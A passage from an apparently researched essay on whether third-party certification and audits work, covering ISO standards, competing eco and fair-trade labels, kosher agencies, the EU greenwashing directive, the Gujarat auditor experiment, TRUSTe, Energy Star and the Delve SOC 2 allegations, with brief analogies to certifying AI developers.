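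Decoupling means getting certified without changing how the company works. Olivier Boiral, a management scholar, has compared companies that seek ISO certificates to students who care more about the diploma than the education. The comparison suggests that an audit will be least informative when the company knows the date in advance, because it can tidy its records beforehand and relax afterwards, as a student might forget the course after the exam.

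The US Food and Drug Administration inspects medical-device factories, so researchers can compare ISO 9000 certificates with the findings of inspectors who don't depend on the factories for fees. *The Influence of ISO 9000 Certification on Process Compliance* (2015) matched certified factories with similar uncertified ones and followed them over time. Factories that certified early had significantly better compliance than their matches. The advantage was smaller for those that certified late, and compliance deteriorated in the years after certification.

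Certifiers' visits evidently did not keep these factories as compliant as they were when they first qualified. This casts some doubt on the idea that regular outside audits prevent shirking, but doesn't refute it, since compliance might have fallen faster without audits, and medical devices differ from air pollution.

The weaker result for late adopters fits the prediction that buyers learn less from a label as it spreads. One possible reason is that the early factories were keen to improve, while later ones were responding to customers who wanted a certificate on file. Another is that certifiers became more lenient as they competed for the growing business. The study can't separate these explanations, because both would leave late adopters with a smaller advantage.

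Potoski and Prakash treat ISO 14001 as a club whose members share a reputation, and they note that membership does little to distinguish firms once everyone has joined. That is bad for a firm that paid to stand out, but not necessarily for the public. If certification improved practice, universal adoption would be the best outcome, even though buyers could no longer use the label to choose between firms. If it mostly identified firms that were already good, universal adoption would destroy most of its value. Similarly, an AI standard whose label no longer distinguished between developers would be acceptable only if there was other evidence that certified developers had changed what they do.

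### Many certifiers sharing one name

When UL passed a bad product, it mainly hurt its own reputation. A careless ISO 9001 certificate also hurts certifiers that had nothing to do with it. Suppose there are 50 certifiers of equal size, and a scandal costs them $100 million in lost business because customers stop trusting ISO 9001. If the loss is spread evenly, the guilty certifier loses only $2 million, so it still comes out ahead if the lax pass earned it an extra $5 million, whereas a single owner of the mark would have lost the full $100 million.

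Certifiers put their own names on their certificates, so the blame for a lax audit should fall on the certifier responsible. This works only if buyers can tell which certifiers are strict. A purchasing department with hundreds of suppliers may check only that each has a certificate, and a supplier that knows this has little reason to pay for a more demanding auditor.

Accreditation is supposed to make up for what buyers don't know about certifiers. The International Accreditation Forum (IAF), an association of national accreditation bodies, set up an agreement under which members recognise each other's accreditations. A buyer in Canada can then accept a certificate from an accredited certifier in Thailand without learning anything about Thai accreditation. But most buyers can't tell a certificate backed by a weak accreditor from one backed by a strict accreditor.

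Certifiers can also hold accreditation from more than one country. *Course of business 2025*, the annual report of the Swiss certifier SQS, describes the Swiss Accreditation Service as by far its most important accreditor, ahead of Italy's Accredia. This is normal for a firm with clients abroad and doesn't suggest that it is seeking a lenient accreditor. But certifiers generally pay for their own accreditation, so where they can choose their accreditor, accreditors may face a milder version of the pressure on certifiers to be lenient. EU law tries to prevent this by allowing each member state only one national accreditation body and forbidding these bodies from competing with one another.

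Clients also have some bargaining power. SQS reports that ISO 9001, ISO 14001 and the occupational health standard ISO 45001 have made up 66% to 70% of its certifications over the past five years. A client that buys all three from one certifier can withdraw three contracts at once.

An accreditor's strongest penalty is to withdraw recognition. OSHA could not do this to UL because UL was too important, but most certifiers of ISO standards are small enough for an accreditor to expel. Accreditation is voluntary, however, so an expelled certifier can keep issuing ISO 9001 certificates, and expulsion hurts it only if buyers look for the accreditor's name on them.

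### What openness delivered

The open text did spread, and it gave people in unrelated industries a shared vocabulary. Staff at a hospital, a foundry or a software company will all understand an auditor who asks to see a record of corrective action. The standards' shared structure also makes each new one cheaper to adopt. Sergio Mujica, ISO's secretary-general, said in ESG News' *ISO Sets New Global Standard for Environmental Performance* that the 2026 edition of ISO 14001 fits together with ISO's other management-system standards, and a company that already runs one system can reuse much of its paperwork and staff for the next.

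There is real evidence that practice improved, but it is strongest for early adopters and for plants that implemented the standard seriously. A certificate does not show whether a plant belongs to either group. The most ISO can do about this is rewrite the requirements and hope that auditors apply them well. In its guide to the new edition, *ISO 9001:2026 published on September 16, 2026*, the American certifier NSF expects auditors to pay more attention to leadership, resilience and the management of change, and to keep emphasizing results rather than paperwork. Whether a particular auditor does so will depend on the auditor's employer.

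ISO also revises these standards slowly. The previous editions of ISO 9001 and ISO 14001 both date from 2015, and each stood for about eleven years. AIUC tests its certified agents every quarter, which would come to about 44 rounds of tests in that time. A standard that has to last eleven years can require companies to look for new dangers, but it can't list the ones that emerge after it is published.

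## Do competing ethical labels lower the bar?

Certifiers of ISO 14001 all use the same standard. The owners of ethical labels promise shoppers that making a product did little harm to forests, fish or farm workers, and they usually write their own standards. They can therefore compete on how strict those standards are, as well as on price and service.

Label inflation is the loss of meaning in a label when its criteria or checks get weaker, or when similar labels multiply. A coffee scheme might lower the wage it requires farms to pay, or keep the wage rule but inspect farms every three years instead of every year. Even if the scheme changes nothing, its label can lose meaning when ten similar logos appear on the same shelf. Outsiders can spot weaker criteria by comparing two editions of the scheme's rules. Weaker checks are harder to see, and no one in particular is to blame when similar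 labels multiply.

*Choosing the Right Eco-Label for Your Product* (Delmas, Nairn-Birch and Balzarova, 2013) puts the number of environmental label programmes at more than 435 worldwide, up from about a dozen in the 1990s. *Label Confusion* (Harbaugh, Maxwell and Roussillon, 2011) sorts an earlier list of 363 by owner and finds 209 run by non-governmental organisations, 59 by industry groups, 53 by governments and 42 by for-profit firms. The European Environmental Bureau, a campaign group, puts the number in the EU at 230 in its September 2026 press release *New EU greenwashing law makes sustainable shopping easier*, and says almost half of them have very weak verification or none.

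### When shoppers can't tell which label is strict

A shopper who sees an unfamiliar label has to guess both how good the product is and how demanding the label is. If a huge sport utility vehicle carries a low-emission label, the shopper may decide that the label is easy to get. Harbaugh and colleagues call this the Groucho effect, after Groucho Marx's joke about not wanting to join a club that would accept him as a member. It hurts firms that have improved but still have a bad reputation, and these firms have the most to gain from a believable label.

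In the simplest example, product quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and shoppers think the label's standard is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range. If no label existed, shoppers would guess that a product's quality is 0.5. A label raises that guess to 0.75 on average if they know the standard, but only to 0.67 if they don't.

The damage grows with the number of labels. If shoppers can't tell the labels apart, any one of them shows only that the product met the easiest label's standard. The table extends the same example, assuming that every firm that qualifies for a label gets one.

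| Labels on the market | Products that qualify for at least one | Guessed quality with a label | Guessed quality without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 80% | 0.58 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 91% | 0.54 | 0.08 |
| 30 | 97% | 0.52 | 0.03 |

Harbaugh and colleagues counted more than 30 labels for forest products. With that many, a label in this example barely changes shoppers' guess, moving it from 0.50 to 0.52. Yet firms have more reason than ever to buy one, because a product without a label now looks terrible. The growing number of labels made each one nearly meaningless, even though no label owner relaxed its standard.

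In Lerner and Tirole's model of forum shopping, by contrast, users know how lenient each certifier is, so a wider choice of certifiers gives firms more ways to prove their quality. Which model fits depends on the buyer. Harbaugh and colleagues say their model suits consumer goods better than raw materials, because manufacturers have good reason to find out what their suppliers' certificates mean. AI products have both kinds of buyer. A bank's security team can read the requirements behind AIUC-1, but a small shop owner who wants an AI agent to answer emails probably won't.

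One remedy is to make a single label so familiar that shoppers expect to see it. Germany's Blue Angel and the Nordic Swan had this advantage over the EU's own ecolabel in most product categories. This remedy works even if the label is no stricter than the others, because shoppers learn something when a product lacks it.

### When an easier label is also cheaper

Competition between labels can cause problems even if shoppers understand every label perfectly. Fischer and Lyon's *Competing Environmental Labels* models two labels, one with a standard set by a campaign group to maximize total environmental improvement and the other with a standard set by an industry association to maximize total profit. Firms differ in what it costs them to improve. Buyers pay more for greener products, but each further improvement is worth less to them than the last.

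In the paper's worked example, firms' costs per unit of improvement are spread evenly between 0.1 and 1.1. The last column below multiplies each standard by the share of firms that meet it.

| Label | Improvement required | Share of firms | Total improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign group's label, alone | 9.00 | 15.6% | 1.40 |
| Industry label, alone | 2.16 | 43.2% | 0.94 |
| Campaign group's label, with a rival | 9.00 | 8.4% | 0.76 |
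| Industry label, with a rival | 1.53 | 42.3% | 0.65 |

(The paper's own table prints 1.629 for the last standard, but its text has 1.529, which matches the price it reports.)

A firm that spends 0.2 per unit of improvement earns an extra 2.30 from buyers under the campaign group's label and spends 1.80 on improvements, so it gains 0.50. Under the easier label, it earns an extra 0.93 and spends 0.31, so it gains 0.62. It therefore switches, and its improvement falls from 9 to 1.53. A firm that spends 0.5 per unit would lose money under the campaign group's label but adopts the easier one, so its improvement rises from 0 to 1.53.

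With these costs, the two effects cancel out exactly. Half of all firms now carry a label, up from less than a sixth, but the environment is no better off. Counting certified firms would therefore greatly overstate the benefit of competition between labels.

In the simulations, adding an industry label tended to do harm when most firms could improve cheaply, because the strict label would have won many of them on its own. It helped when only a few specialists could improve cheaply and everyone else needed an easier first step. The campaign group sometimes loosened its own standard to win firms back, and the environment suffered whenever it did. The industry made more money with two labels than with only its own. Fischer and Lyon suggest that rival labels may be useful while an industry is still learning to improve, and that merging them may be better later.

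Trellis' *How to Maximize the Performance of Ecolabels*, a reply to Lyon, argues that stricter labels from non-profits don't always have the greatest impact. The model partly supports this, since a standard that only a sixth of firms can meet has no effect on the rest. But the model adds up improvements across firms, which makes more sense for pollution than for severe AI risks. If one careless developer could cause a disaster, extra care by the others might not make up for it. An easy label that the careless developer adopted could then do more good than the model suggests, if its few requirements covered the dangers that matter.

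### Splits over coffee, fish and company ethics

Fair Trade USA, which certifies products for the American market, left Fairtrade International, the global body behind the Fairtrade mark, at the end of 2011. It left mainly because it wanted to certify coffee from large plantations, while Fairtrade International certified coffee only from organisations of small farmers. Fair Trade USA argued that hired plantation workers deserved the benefits too. Its critics feared that plantations would take sales from the smallholders the movement had set out to help.

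Whether this lowered the bar is debatable, since a new group of poor people could now benefit. But it left American shoppers with two organisations with easily confused names. Both were non-profits, so the split can't be blamed on shareholders. *Inefficient NGO labels*, a paper that models competition between such groups, points out that a group seeking impact depends on firms adopting its label, which gives even a charity a reason to accommodate large buyers.

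Some retailers have gone further and replaced an outside label with their own. In 2017 the British supermarket Sainsbury's replaced the Fairtrade mark on its own-brand tea with the words "Fairly Traded". Under Fairtrade, farmers' groups receive an extra payment and decide how to spend it. Under the supermarket's scheme, they had to apply for the money to a body that the company had set up, and they objected to losing control. Shoppers saw only a slight change of wording, but Sainsbury's now controlled both the label and the commitments behind it.

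Disputes over the Marine Stewardship Council (MSC), whose blue label appears on wild-caught fish, are mostly about how certifiers interpret its criteria. The MSC writes the standard, and fisheries choose and pay outside certifiers to assess them. Conservation groups have long complained that the certifiers are too generous, especially to fisheries that accidentally catch sharks or turtles. They also point out that the MSC earns royalties on fish sold under its label. The MSC replies that fisheries often improve to qualify and that many certificates require further improvements. The label has had no rival of comparable size, so competition between certifiers, or the MSC's wish to grow, would explain any leniency better than competition between labels.

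The recent dispute over B Corps is about which companies should qualify. B Lab, a non-profit, certifies companies as B Corps for their social and environmental conduct. Its old system required 80 points on a long assessment, and a company could make up for a weak area with points from a strong one. Nespresso, the coffee-capsule business owned by Nestlé, qualified in 2022, which dismayed some smaller B Corps. In February 2025 the soap maker Dr. Bronner's announced it would give up its certificate, arguing that admitting multinationals had compromised the label.

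In the model of Harbaugh and colleagues, a firm with a poor reputation can "spoil" a label for the others, which gives reputable firms a reason to leave. The Belgian cleaning-products maker Ecover did much the same in 2009 when it boycotted the EU Ecolabel. According to Delmas and colleagues, Ecover said the label's lax standards let in weaker performers and harmed Ecover's reputation. Such a complaint is hard to judge because a company with a green image gains when fewer companies carry the label, whether or not the standards are lax.

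B Lab published new standards in April 2025 that replace the points total with minimum requirements in every area. It had been working on them for several years, so Dr. Bronner's didn't prompt the change. But the change shows that the owner of a well-known label may tighten its standards when members and critics keep complaining.

### How the timber industry's label got stricter

Environmental groups, including Greenpeace and the World Wildlife Fund, started the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) in 1993, after governments failed to agree on a global forest treaty. A year later the American Forest & Paper Association, a trade body, created the Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI), which gave its members more flexibility. Fischer and Lyon model almost exactly this situation, and they describe how fiercely the FSC's supporters reacted. In 2005 a group of them took out a full-page advertisement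 in the *New York Times* comparing the SFI to a fox guarding a henhouse.

An industry label is less useful to companies when environmentalists publicly denounce it, and industry schemes had trouble winning over groups of large timber buyers. Overdevest (2010), in *Comparing Forest Certification Schemes*, describes what followed as "ratcheting", in which the industry-backed scheme moved towards its stricter rival, the FSC. The FSC also made some of its principles easier for industry to accept.

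Later revisions fit the story less neatly. When both schemes revised their rules in 2010, requirements changed on 27 of 48 issues that American forest standards might cover, from the size of clear-cuts to workers' wages. The gap between the schemes widened on 21 of those 27, usually because the FSC added requirements where it was already stricter. The SFI mostly added requirements on matters such as worker training, public education and how a forest looks after logging. These help the industry's reputation, and firms might do many of them anyway. In 2015, however, the SFI tightened its rules on chemicals, plantations and tribal land, where it had been weaker than the FSC.

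Competition did not weaken the rules overall, since one scheme or the other loosened them on only five of the 48 issues in 2010. But the two labels were still not equivalent. On indigenous peoples' rights, the FSC required logging companies to get the free, prior and informed consent of the people affected, while the SFI required a written policy acknowledging a commitment to respect their rights. A furniture buyer who only skimmed summaries of the two schemes could easily think their requirements were the same.

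The SFI and similar schemes, which are easier to meet, also grew larger than the FSC. Fischer and Lyon cite 2012 figures of 232 million hectares certified under these schemes and 143 million under the FSC.

### Why kosher agencies check each other

Buyers can't taste whether meat is kosher, so if they had to detect bad certificates themselves, kosher labels should be among the least reliable, as they were in the 1920s. New York City's Department of Markets estimated in 1925 that 40% of the meat sold as kosher in the city was not kosher (Lytton, 2014, *Competitive Third-Party Regulation*). By the late 1930s, the city and state together had 16 full-time inspectors for 18,000 kosher food businesses.

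Packaged food made honest certification cheap per item, because an inspector's visit to a factory can cover thousands of tins, while a visit to a butcher covers a small amount of meat. Companies had often paid individual rabbis directly to certify products, and the packet might carry only a generic letter K. From 1950, Rabbi Alexander Rosenberg built up the certification service of the Orthodox Union (OU), which later made the restaurant Jezebel change its name. Companies paid the OU's head office, its inspectors drew fixed salaries, and the products it certified carried a distinctive symbol. *Who says It's Kosher?*, a history of the field, traces the modern system to a combination of rabbinical organisations, trademark law and management controls inside factories.

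Owning a distinctive symbol gave the OU a reputation to protect, but the credit rating agencies had famous names too. Kosher certifiers are also constrained by their dependence on each other. An agency that certifies ice cream has to decide whether to accept another agency's certificate for the vanilla extract in it. If the vanilla isn't kosher, neither is the ice cream. The ice cream's certifier therefore has a strong reason to investigate the vanilla's certifier, and the expertise to do it.

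This also gives clients a reason to avoid lenient agencies. Suppose a vanilla maker picks one to save money. If the agencies that certify biscuits and ice cream won't accept its certificate, the vanilla maker loses the makers of those products as customers and has to pay for a better certificate. Applicants usually look for the most lenient certifier that buyers will believe. Here the buyers' own certifiers decide which certificates are acceptable, and they are hard to fool. Rival agencies therefore raise p in the honesty condition.

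More than 300 agencies certify kosher food in the United States, but the five largest have over 80% of the market. Their trade association can't formally punish anyone, but it can spread the word about a certifier whose work is poor, and the others can then stop relying on it.

Some shoppers are unusually watchful as well. About 12 million Americans buy food because it is kosher, and 8% of them, roughly a million people, are religious Jews. Many in this group read the agencies' alerts, call their hotlines about suspicious packets and warn each other. The other 92%, who may buy kosher food for reasons such as health or taste, benefit from their vigilance.

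Lytton's evidence that the system works is encouraging, though some of it comes from the agencies themselves. The OU certifies about half a million products a year. Its legal department investigates around 500 questionable uses of its symbol and acts on about 50. These cases include only the problems that somebody noticed. New York State's inspectors provided an outside check. Between 2005 and 2010 they made more than 3,700 inspections of nearly 900 factories, found four violations of the state's kosher fraud law and issued 16 warnings. The state dismissed almost all of them in 2011 to save money. Lytton accepts that this evidence is not conclusive, partly because rabbis disagree about what the rules should be and there is no neutral standard to measure the agencies against.

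Religious commitment probably helps keep kosher standards high. Many of the certifiers believe that causing another Jew to eat forbidden food, even by accident, is a grave sin, and a scheme for coffee or software can't easily copy that. But mutual reliance doesn't depend on religion. Many AI agents run on a model that another company built. An agent's certifier could refuse to rely on a carelessly issued certificate for that model, much as the ice cream's certifier can refuse the vanilla.

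Timber had less of this mutual dependence, but campaign groups publicly compared both sets of rules, and large buyers cared about the result. Coffee shoppers had six or more labels and little help in telling them apart. In both of the better cases, someone with expertise and a stake in the result examined the labels on behalf of people who would not do so themselves. This scrutiny seems to matter more than the number of labels, since kosher food has hundreds of certifiers and fish has one dominant label.

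### Europe bans home-made labels

Since 27 September 2026, the EU has dealt with some of these problems by law. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/825* (2024) prohibits businesses from showing consumers a sustainability label unless a public authority established it or a certification scheme stands behind it. The definition covers any voluntary mark that promotes a product, process or business for its environmental or social characteristics, so it includes fair-trade labels as well as green ones. A qualifying scheme must:

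- publish its requirements, and consult experts and other interested parties when writing them;
- admit every business that can meet them, on fair and transparent terms;
- have procedures for suspending or withdrawing the label;
- use a third party, independent of both the scheme owner and the business, to monitor compliance.

Alice Chonik of the French consumer-protection authority told the cosmetics-industry news service CosmeticOBS that the law previously did not define a label. Inspectors could act only when a particular label misled people, for instance when a company kept using one after leaving the scheme. They will still treat such cases as misleading commercial practices, but the directive adds a rule that they can apply without proving that shoppers were misled.

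The rule mainly targets weak checking. It should also remove logos that companies invented for themselves, including any registered as ordinary trademarks. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) therefore advised companies to review their brand portfolios as well as their packaging. A supermarket could still own a "fairly traded" scheme, but it would have to let competitors join and hire an independent monitor.

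The directive does much less about weak criteria, because it doesn't specify how demanding a scheme has to be. Two labels with very different standards can both qualify, and shoppers still have to work out which is stricter. Published requirements will at least make it easier for campaign groups to compare labels, as they did with timber.

The independence rule is easy for inspectors to apply because it is based on a scheme's structure, but it would exclude honest scheme owners as well as dishonest ones. The OU owns its symbol and employs the people who inspect the factories, as UL did for most of its history. Neither mark is a sustainability label, so the directive doesn't affect them, but both earned trust with a structure that it would forbid. AIUC-1 would also fail the independence test, because AIUC runs the technical evaluations itself.

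The law also has gaps. It covers only sales to consumers, according to guidance from Travalyst (2024), a coalition of travel companies, so it doesn't apply to labels that one business shows another. Most AI certificates are aimed at business customers, so an EU law modelled on this one would miss them. Gros (2026) adds in *Brussels has a one-legged plan to fight greenwashing* that companies can no longer make unfounded environmental claims but have no clear way to prove true ones. The Commission had proposed a companion law on how to substantiate such claims, but negotiations over it stalled in 2025.

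The rules had applied for only about ten weeks by early December 2026, so it is too early to measure their effects. Some label owners had prepared for them. The Carbon Trust's *ECGT Directive explained* sets out how the Trust's scheme meets the criteria and warns that products already on the shelves must comply too. Firms may also be moving towards official labels, which the directive accepts automatically. The EU Ecolabel covered 116,692 products in March 2026, 7% more than six months earlier (European Commission, 2026). This growth may have little to do with the new law, because it came before the ban took effect and the Commission was promoting its own label.

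The European Environmental Bureau has called on governments to apply the rules promptly. Enforcers will have to check more than whether a scheme has a formally independent monitor, because a monitor can meet the legal test and still depend on fees from the companies it checks.

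## How reliable are the audits behind labels?

In the Indian state of Gujarat, formally independent auditors depended on fees from the factories they checked. Since 1996, factories there with a high potential to pollute have had to hire a private auditor. The auditor visits three times a year, measures emissions from the chimneys and drains, and reports to the state's pollution regulator. The rules look strict. An audit team needs specialist degrees and a licence renewed every two years. An audit firm may not check the same factory for more than three years in a row, and it can lose its licence for filing false figures.

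*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes factory audits whose results almost nobody trusted. The regulator gave the reports little more than a formal glance, and factory owners asked a court to abolish the audits because the regulator never followed them up. The owners paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit on average, but proper sampling and laboratory work at a typical textile mill cost about 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the samples.

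### Taking the choice away from the factory

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment covering 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. About half the plants, picked at random, had to accept a new four-part arrangement, while the others kept hiring their own auditors.

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work, whatever the readings were.
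- Engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, the fund paid 52,500 rupees per audit to the more accurate half of the auditors and only 35,000 to the least accurate quarter.

Colleges repeated a fifth of the readings, so an auditor who made up the figures for ten visits would have had an 89% chance of a college re-checking at least one of them.

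Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-tested some of the plants that hired their own auditors. Those auditors did not know that their plants could be re-tested. The table shows estimates from that round as shares of all pollution readings.

| Arrangement | Within the legal limit, according to re-tests | Within the legal limit, according to auditors | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant hires the auditor | 55.7% | 84.5% | 28.8 points |
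| New arrangement | 61.5% | 66.9% | 5.4 points |

The new arrangement removed about four-fifths of the false passes. Under the old one, auditors hired by the plants reported that 73% of plants emitted fine particles in their chimney smoke at between 75% and 100% of the limit. Re-tests found only 19% of plants in that range and 59% over the limit, compared with 7% over the limit in the auditors' reports. If factories had been aiming to come in just under the limit, the re-tests would have bunched there too. The auditors seem to have written down figures low enough to pass and high enough not to attract attention.

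In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both the old and new arrangements at once, and the same firms reported more honestly under the new one. Their honesty therefore depended on the arrangement, so a licensing body could not have screened for it. This weakens the case for accreditation, because Gujarat's licensed auditors had the skills to measure pollution but often didn't use them under the old arrangement.

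About six months after the last audits, plants under the new arrangement also polluted less than plants in the comparison group, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings spread). For a common measure of water pollution, that would be a drop of about 43 milligrams per litre, more than the legal limit of 30. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference, and capping their readings cuts the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. Most of the improvement was in water, and the estimate for air was small enough to be due to chance.

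The share of readings within the limit hardly rose because the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from an accurate report, made nearly all the cuts in pollution. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit. Plants slightly over the limit could therefore usually ignore an honest audit without facing either penalty. An honest AI audit would probably also improve a developer's conduct only where a customer or regulator was ready to act on a bad result.

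The experiment ran for two years in one state, and about nine in ten of the plants whose audits it studied were in textiles. Duflo and colleagues accept that the effect might fade if the engineering colleges started colluding with the auditors. They also can't say how much each of the four parts of the new arrangement contributed, because every plant in it got all four.

### Auditors who have been there before

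Brands that buy goods from factories abroad use private auditors to check suppliers against a code of conduct on matters such as safety and working hours. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 of these audits at nearly 6,000 suppliers. Auditors reported fewer violations if they had visited that supplier before, if they had less experience or training, if the team was all male, or if the supplier, not the buyer, paid for the audit. The study was observational, so it separates the effects of these factors less reliably than an experiment could.

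These auditors were not assigned at random, so some of the differences may not reflect the quality of the audits. A factory may have fixed what the same team found last time, and a factory that pays for its own audit may be better run. But it is harder to see why poorly trained auditors would keep being sent to safer factories. Familiarity with a site seems to make auditors more lenient, or at least not more observant, even though it ought to help them find problems.

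A certificate from a single visit can also be badly wrong. On 11 September 2012 a fire at Ali Enterprises, a garment factory in Karachi, killed more than 250 workers. A few weeks earlier the factory had been certified to SA8000, a standard on working conditions owned by Social Accountability International, an American non-profit. RINA, an Italian certification company, issued the certificate after relying on a local subcontractor for the inspection. Survivors described locked exits and barred windows that trapped people inside.

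RINA has denied responsibility for the deaths. In 2020 a Pakistani court concluded that arsonists had started the fire and sentenced two men to death. An auditor could not have predicted arson, but a safety audit is supposed to establish whether people can get out however a fire starts. It remains unclear whether the exits were open on the day of the inspection, since a factory that expects auditors can unlock its doors for a day.

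The Ali Enterprises disaster happened at one of many thousands of audited factories, so it is weak evidence of how often audits miss locked doors. It is still alarming, because an accredited certifier had certified the factory against a respected standard and the doors stayed locked. UL had responded to a similar problem by repeatedly sending inspectors back to factories.

### Seals that nobody checked again

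Websites are easier to re-examine than factories, and someone did re-examine the sites with a well-known privacy seal. TRUSTe, founded in 1997, let websites display its seal if they met its rules on handling personal information. Edelman, in *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, took more than 500,000 popular websites and looked up their ratings from SiteAdvisor, a service that tested sites for problems such as spam and harmful downloads. SiteAdvisor rated 5.4% of the sites with TRUSTe's seal as untrustworthy, against 2.5% of the rest. (Edelman disclosed a seat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.)

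A visitor who trusted a site more because it had the seal was therefore making a small mistake, since about 95% of the sealed sites were fine. The difference between sealed and unsealed sites remained after adjusting for popularity and, roughly, type of site. Edelman's explanation is that a seal with light checks attracts the sites that most need one. A privacy seal adds little to a famous shop's reputation, but it can make a site that profits from spam look respectable.

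TRUSTe (2006) rejected Edelman's findings, saying that 12% of applicants failed to get certified and that every successful one had to change its policies, practices or website first. This does not contradict Edelman, because a scheme can make every applicant improve and still certify a worse group than the sites that never applied. TRUSTe's better argument was that its standards rested on informed choice. A site that told visitors how it would use their email addresses might therefore qualify for the seal and still send them a lot of spam. But few visitors would have known that the seal allowed this.

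Edelman's *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* compares the TRUSTe privacy seal with its competitor BBBOnline, which had somewhat stricter requirements and seems to have done better. Two schemes are too few for firm conclusions, but the comparison suggests that the problem was light checks rather than privacy seals in general.

In November 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that TRUSTe, which told the public that it re-examined certified companies every year, had skipped this review more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000 to settle the case. A settlement is not a court's finding, but TRUSTe conceded that it had missed some reviews, which it said were fewer than 10% of those due. Visitors could not have noticed, because the seal looked the same whether or not TRUSTe had done the review.

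The US government's Energy Star label had even less checking at the start. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, invented four manufacturers and applied for labels on 20 products that didn't exist. By March 2010 the programme had approved 15, rejected two and not responded about the other three. The approved products included a petrol-powered alarm clock and an "air cleaner" whose photograph showed a space heater with a feather duster and fly strips attached. Manufacturers were largely certifying themselves, and officials processing their claims often didn't look closely.

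The sting showed that a fraud could get the label, but it didn't measure how common frauds were. When the inspector general of the Environmental Protection Agency, which ran the programme with the Department of Energy, tested 60 labelled products, 59 met the requirements. Established manufacturers had brands to protect and competitors who might test their products, and they seem to have followed the rules with almost no supervision. This supports Akerlof's suggestion that a brand name can make up for missing information, at least for products whose electricity use anyone can measure with a meter.

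From 2011, the agency required manufacturers to have products tested in approved laboratories and reviewed by independent certifiers. The certifiers also had to re-test at least 10% of the product models each year. However, manufacturers still choose and pay their certifiers.

### SOC 2 and the Delve allegations

A similar problem arises in software. American business customers often demand a SOC 2 report from a software supplier before trusting it with their data. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the criteria, and any licensed accounting firm can examine a company against them, so this is closer to ISO 9001 than to the old UL mark. The company describes its systems and lists its security controls, such as deleting a customer's data when the customer leaves. The accountants then design tests, look at the evidence and give an opinion. A Type I report covers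 the design of the controls on a particular date, while a Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period of months.

A SOC 2 report is an accountant's opinion, not a certificate, though companies advertise it much like one. It is also confidential, and customers usually have to ask for a copy.

Delve, an American startup founded in 2023, sells software that helps companies prepare for these audits quickly. In December 2025 a spreadsheet linking to hundreds of its clients' draft audit reports became public, which its chief executive blamed on human error. An anonymous article, *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026), by someone who claims to work for one of those clients, then accused the company of writing the auditors' conclusions itself and using audit firms that merely signed them. It also accused Delve of supplying invented evidence, including minutes of board meetings that never took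 place.

The most repeated figure from the leak does not show that the reports were near-identical. WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker* reports that 493 of 494 were, but DeepDelver arrived at that number by searching the 494 SOC 2 drafts for particular sentences and finding one, about security software on laptops, in 493. Two reports can share a sentence and differ in everything else, and auditors and their clients routinely use standard wording. The test shows that the drafts came from a common template, which Delve does not really dispute.

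DeepDelver has stronger evidence about the test results. All 259 Type II drafts recorded the same conclusions for certain controls, including that the company had no security incidents, lost no customers and made no significant changes to its key staff during the review period. If each company had a 95% chance of making no such staff change in three months, which is generous for startups, the chance that all 259 would make none is about 1 in 590,000. Even at 99% each, it would be only about 7%. The conclusion on security incidents was also missing the same word in every draft, and the one on cyber insurance was not about insurance.

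These were drafts, however, and a template might include placeholder results for the auditors to replace after doing the tests. Some drafts already contained the auditor's verdict before the client had described its business. The verdict may have been a placeholder, and it would be damning only if the auditor later signed it unchanged. DeepDelver alleges that the auditors did sign the same template. Comparing the drafts with the final reports and the auditors' working papers would settle the matter.

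Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims* denies that the company conducts audits or issues compliance reports. In a later announcement, Delve adds that it does not fake evidence, and that independent, licensed audit firms collect the evidence and issue the reports. IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) notes that Delve has called the supposedly ready-made evidence standard templates. Delve's denial that it issues reports does not answer the central accusation, that it wrote the auditors' conclusions. Delve could have written those conclusions, and so done much of the auditors' job, even if independent firms signed the reports.

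Delve offered worried clients a free second audit by an independent firm and a free penetration test, in which a specialist tries to break into the client's systems. It also promised that auditors would talk to clients in channels the clients could see. These are sensible steps, but Delve would introduce clients to the new auditor, so the company whose work is in doubt would still help choose who checks it.

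According to DeepDelver's account, Delve also first quoted $15,000 for SOC 2 and came down to $6,000 when the client threatened to go elsewhere, with a second certification and a 200-hour penetration test included. The client says the test turned out to be an automated scan. Software can cut the cost of gathering evidence, so a cheap audit isn't necessarily a bad one. But a price too low to pay a specialist for the promised hours should worry a buyer, as the price of audits in Gujarat should have worried the regulator.

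According to DeepDelver, quite a few large companies ticked a box without ever opening the report, while stricter ones asked for the penetration test and risk assessment behind it, and the client lost deals as a result. A few careful customers won't expose a false report if the others never hear what they found.

#### What the accountants and the courts have done

The accounting profession relies on peer review, in which accountants from one firm periodically examine another firm's work. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026) describes guidance issued in May 2026 for reviewing firms that do SOC 2 work. It doesn't name Delve, but the AICPA was worried about firms relying too heavily on outside platforms. Reviewers should ask whether a firm's timelines are realistic and whether it adapts its tests to each client. If something looks wrong, they will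 often need to compare about five reports from different partners with each other and with earlier years' reports.

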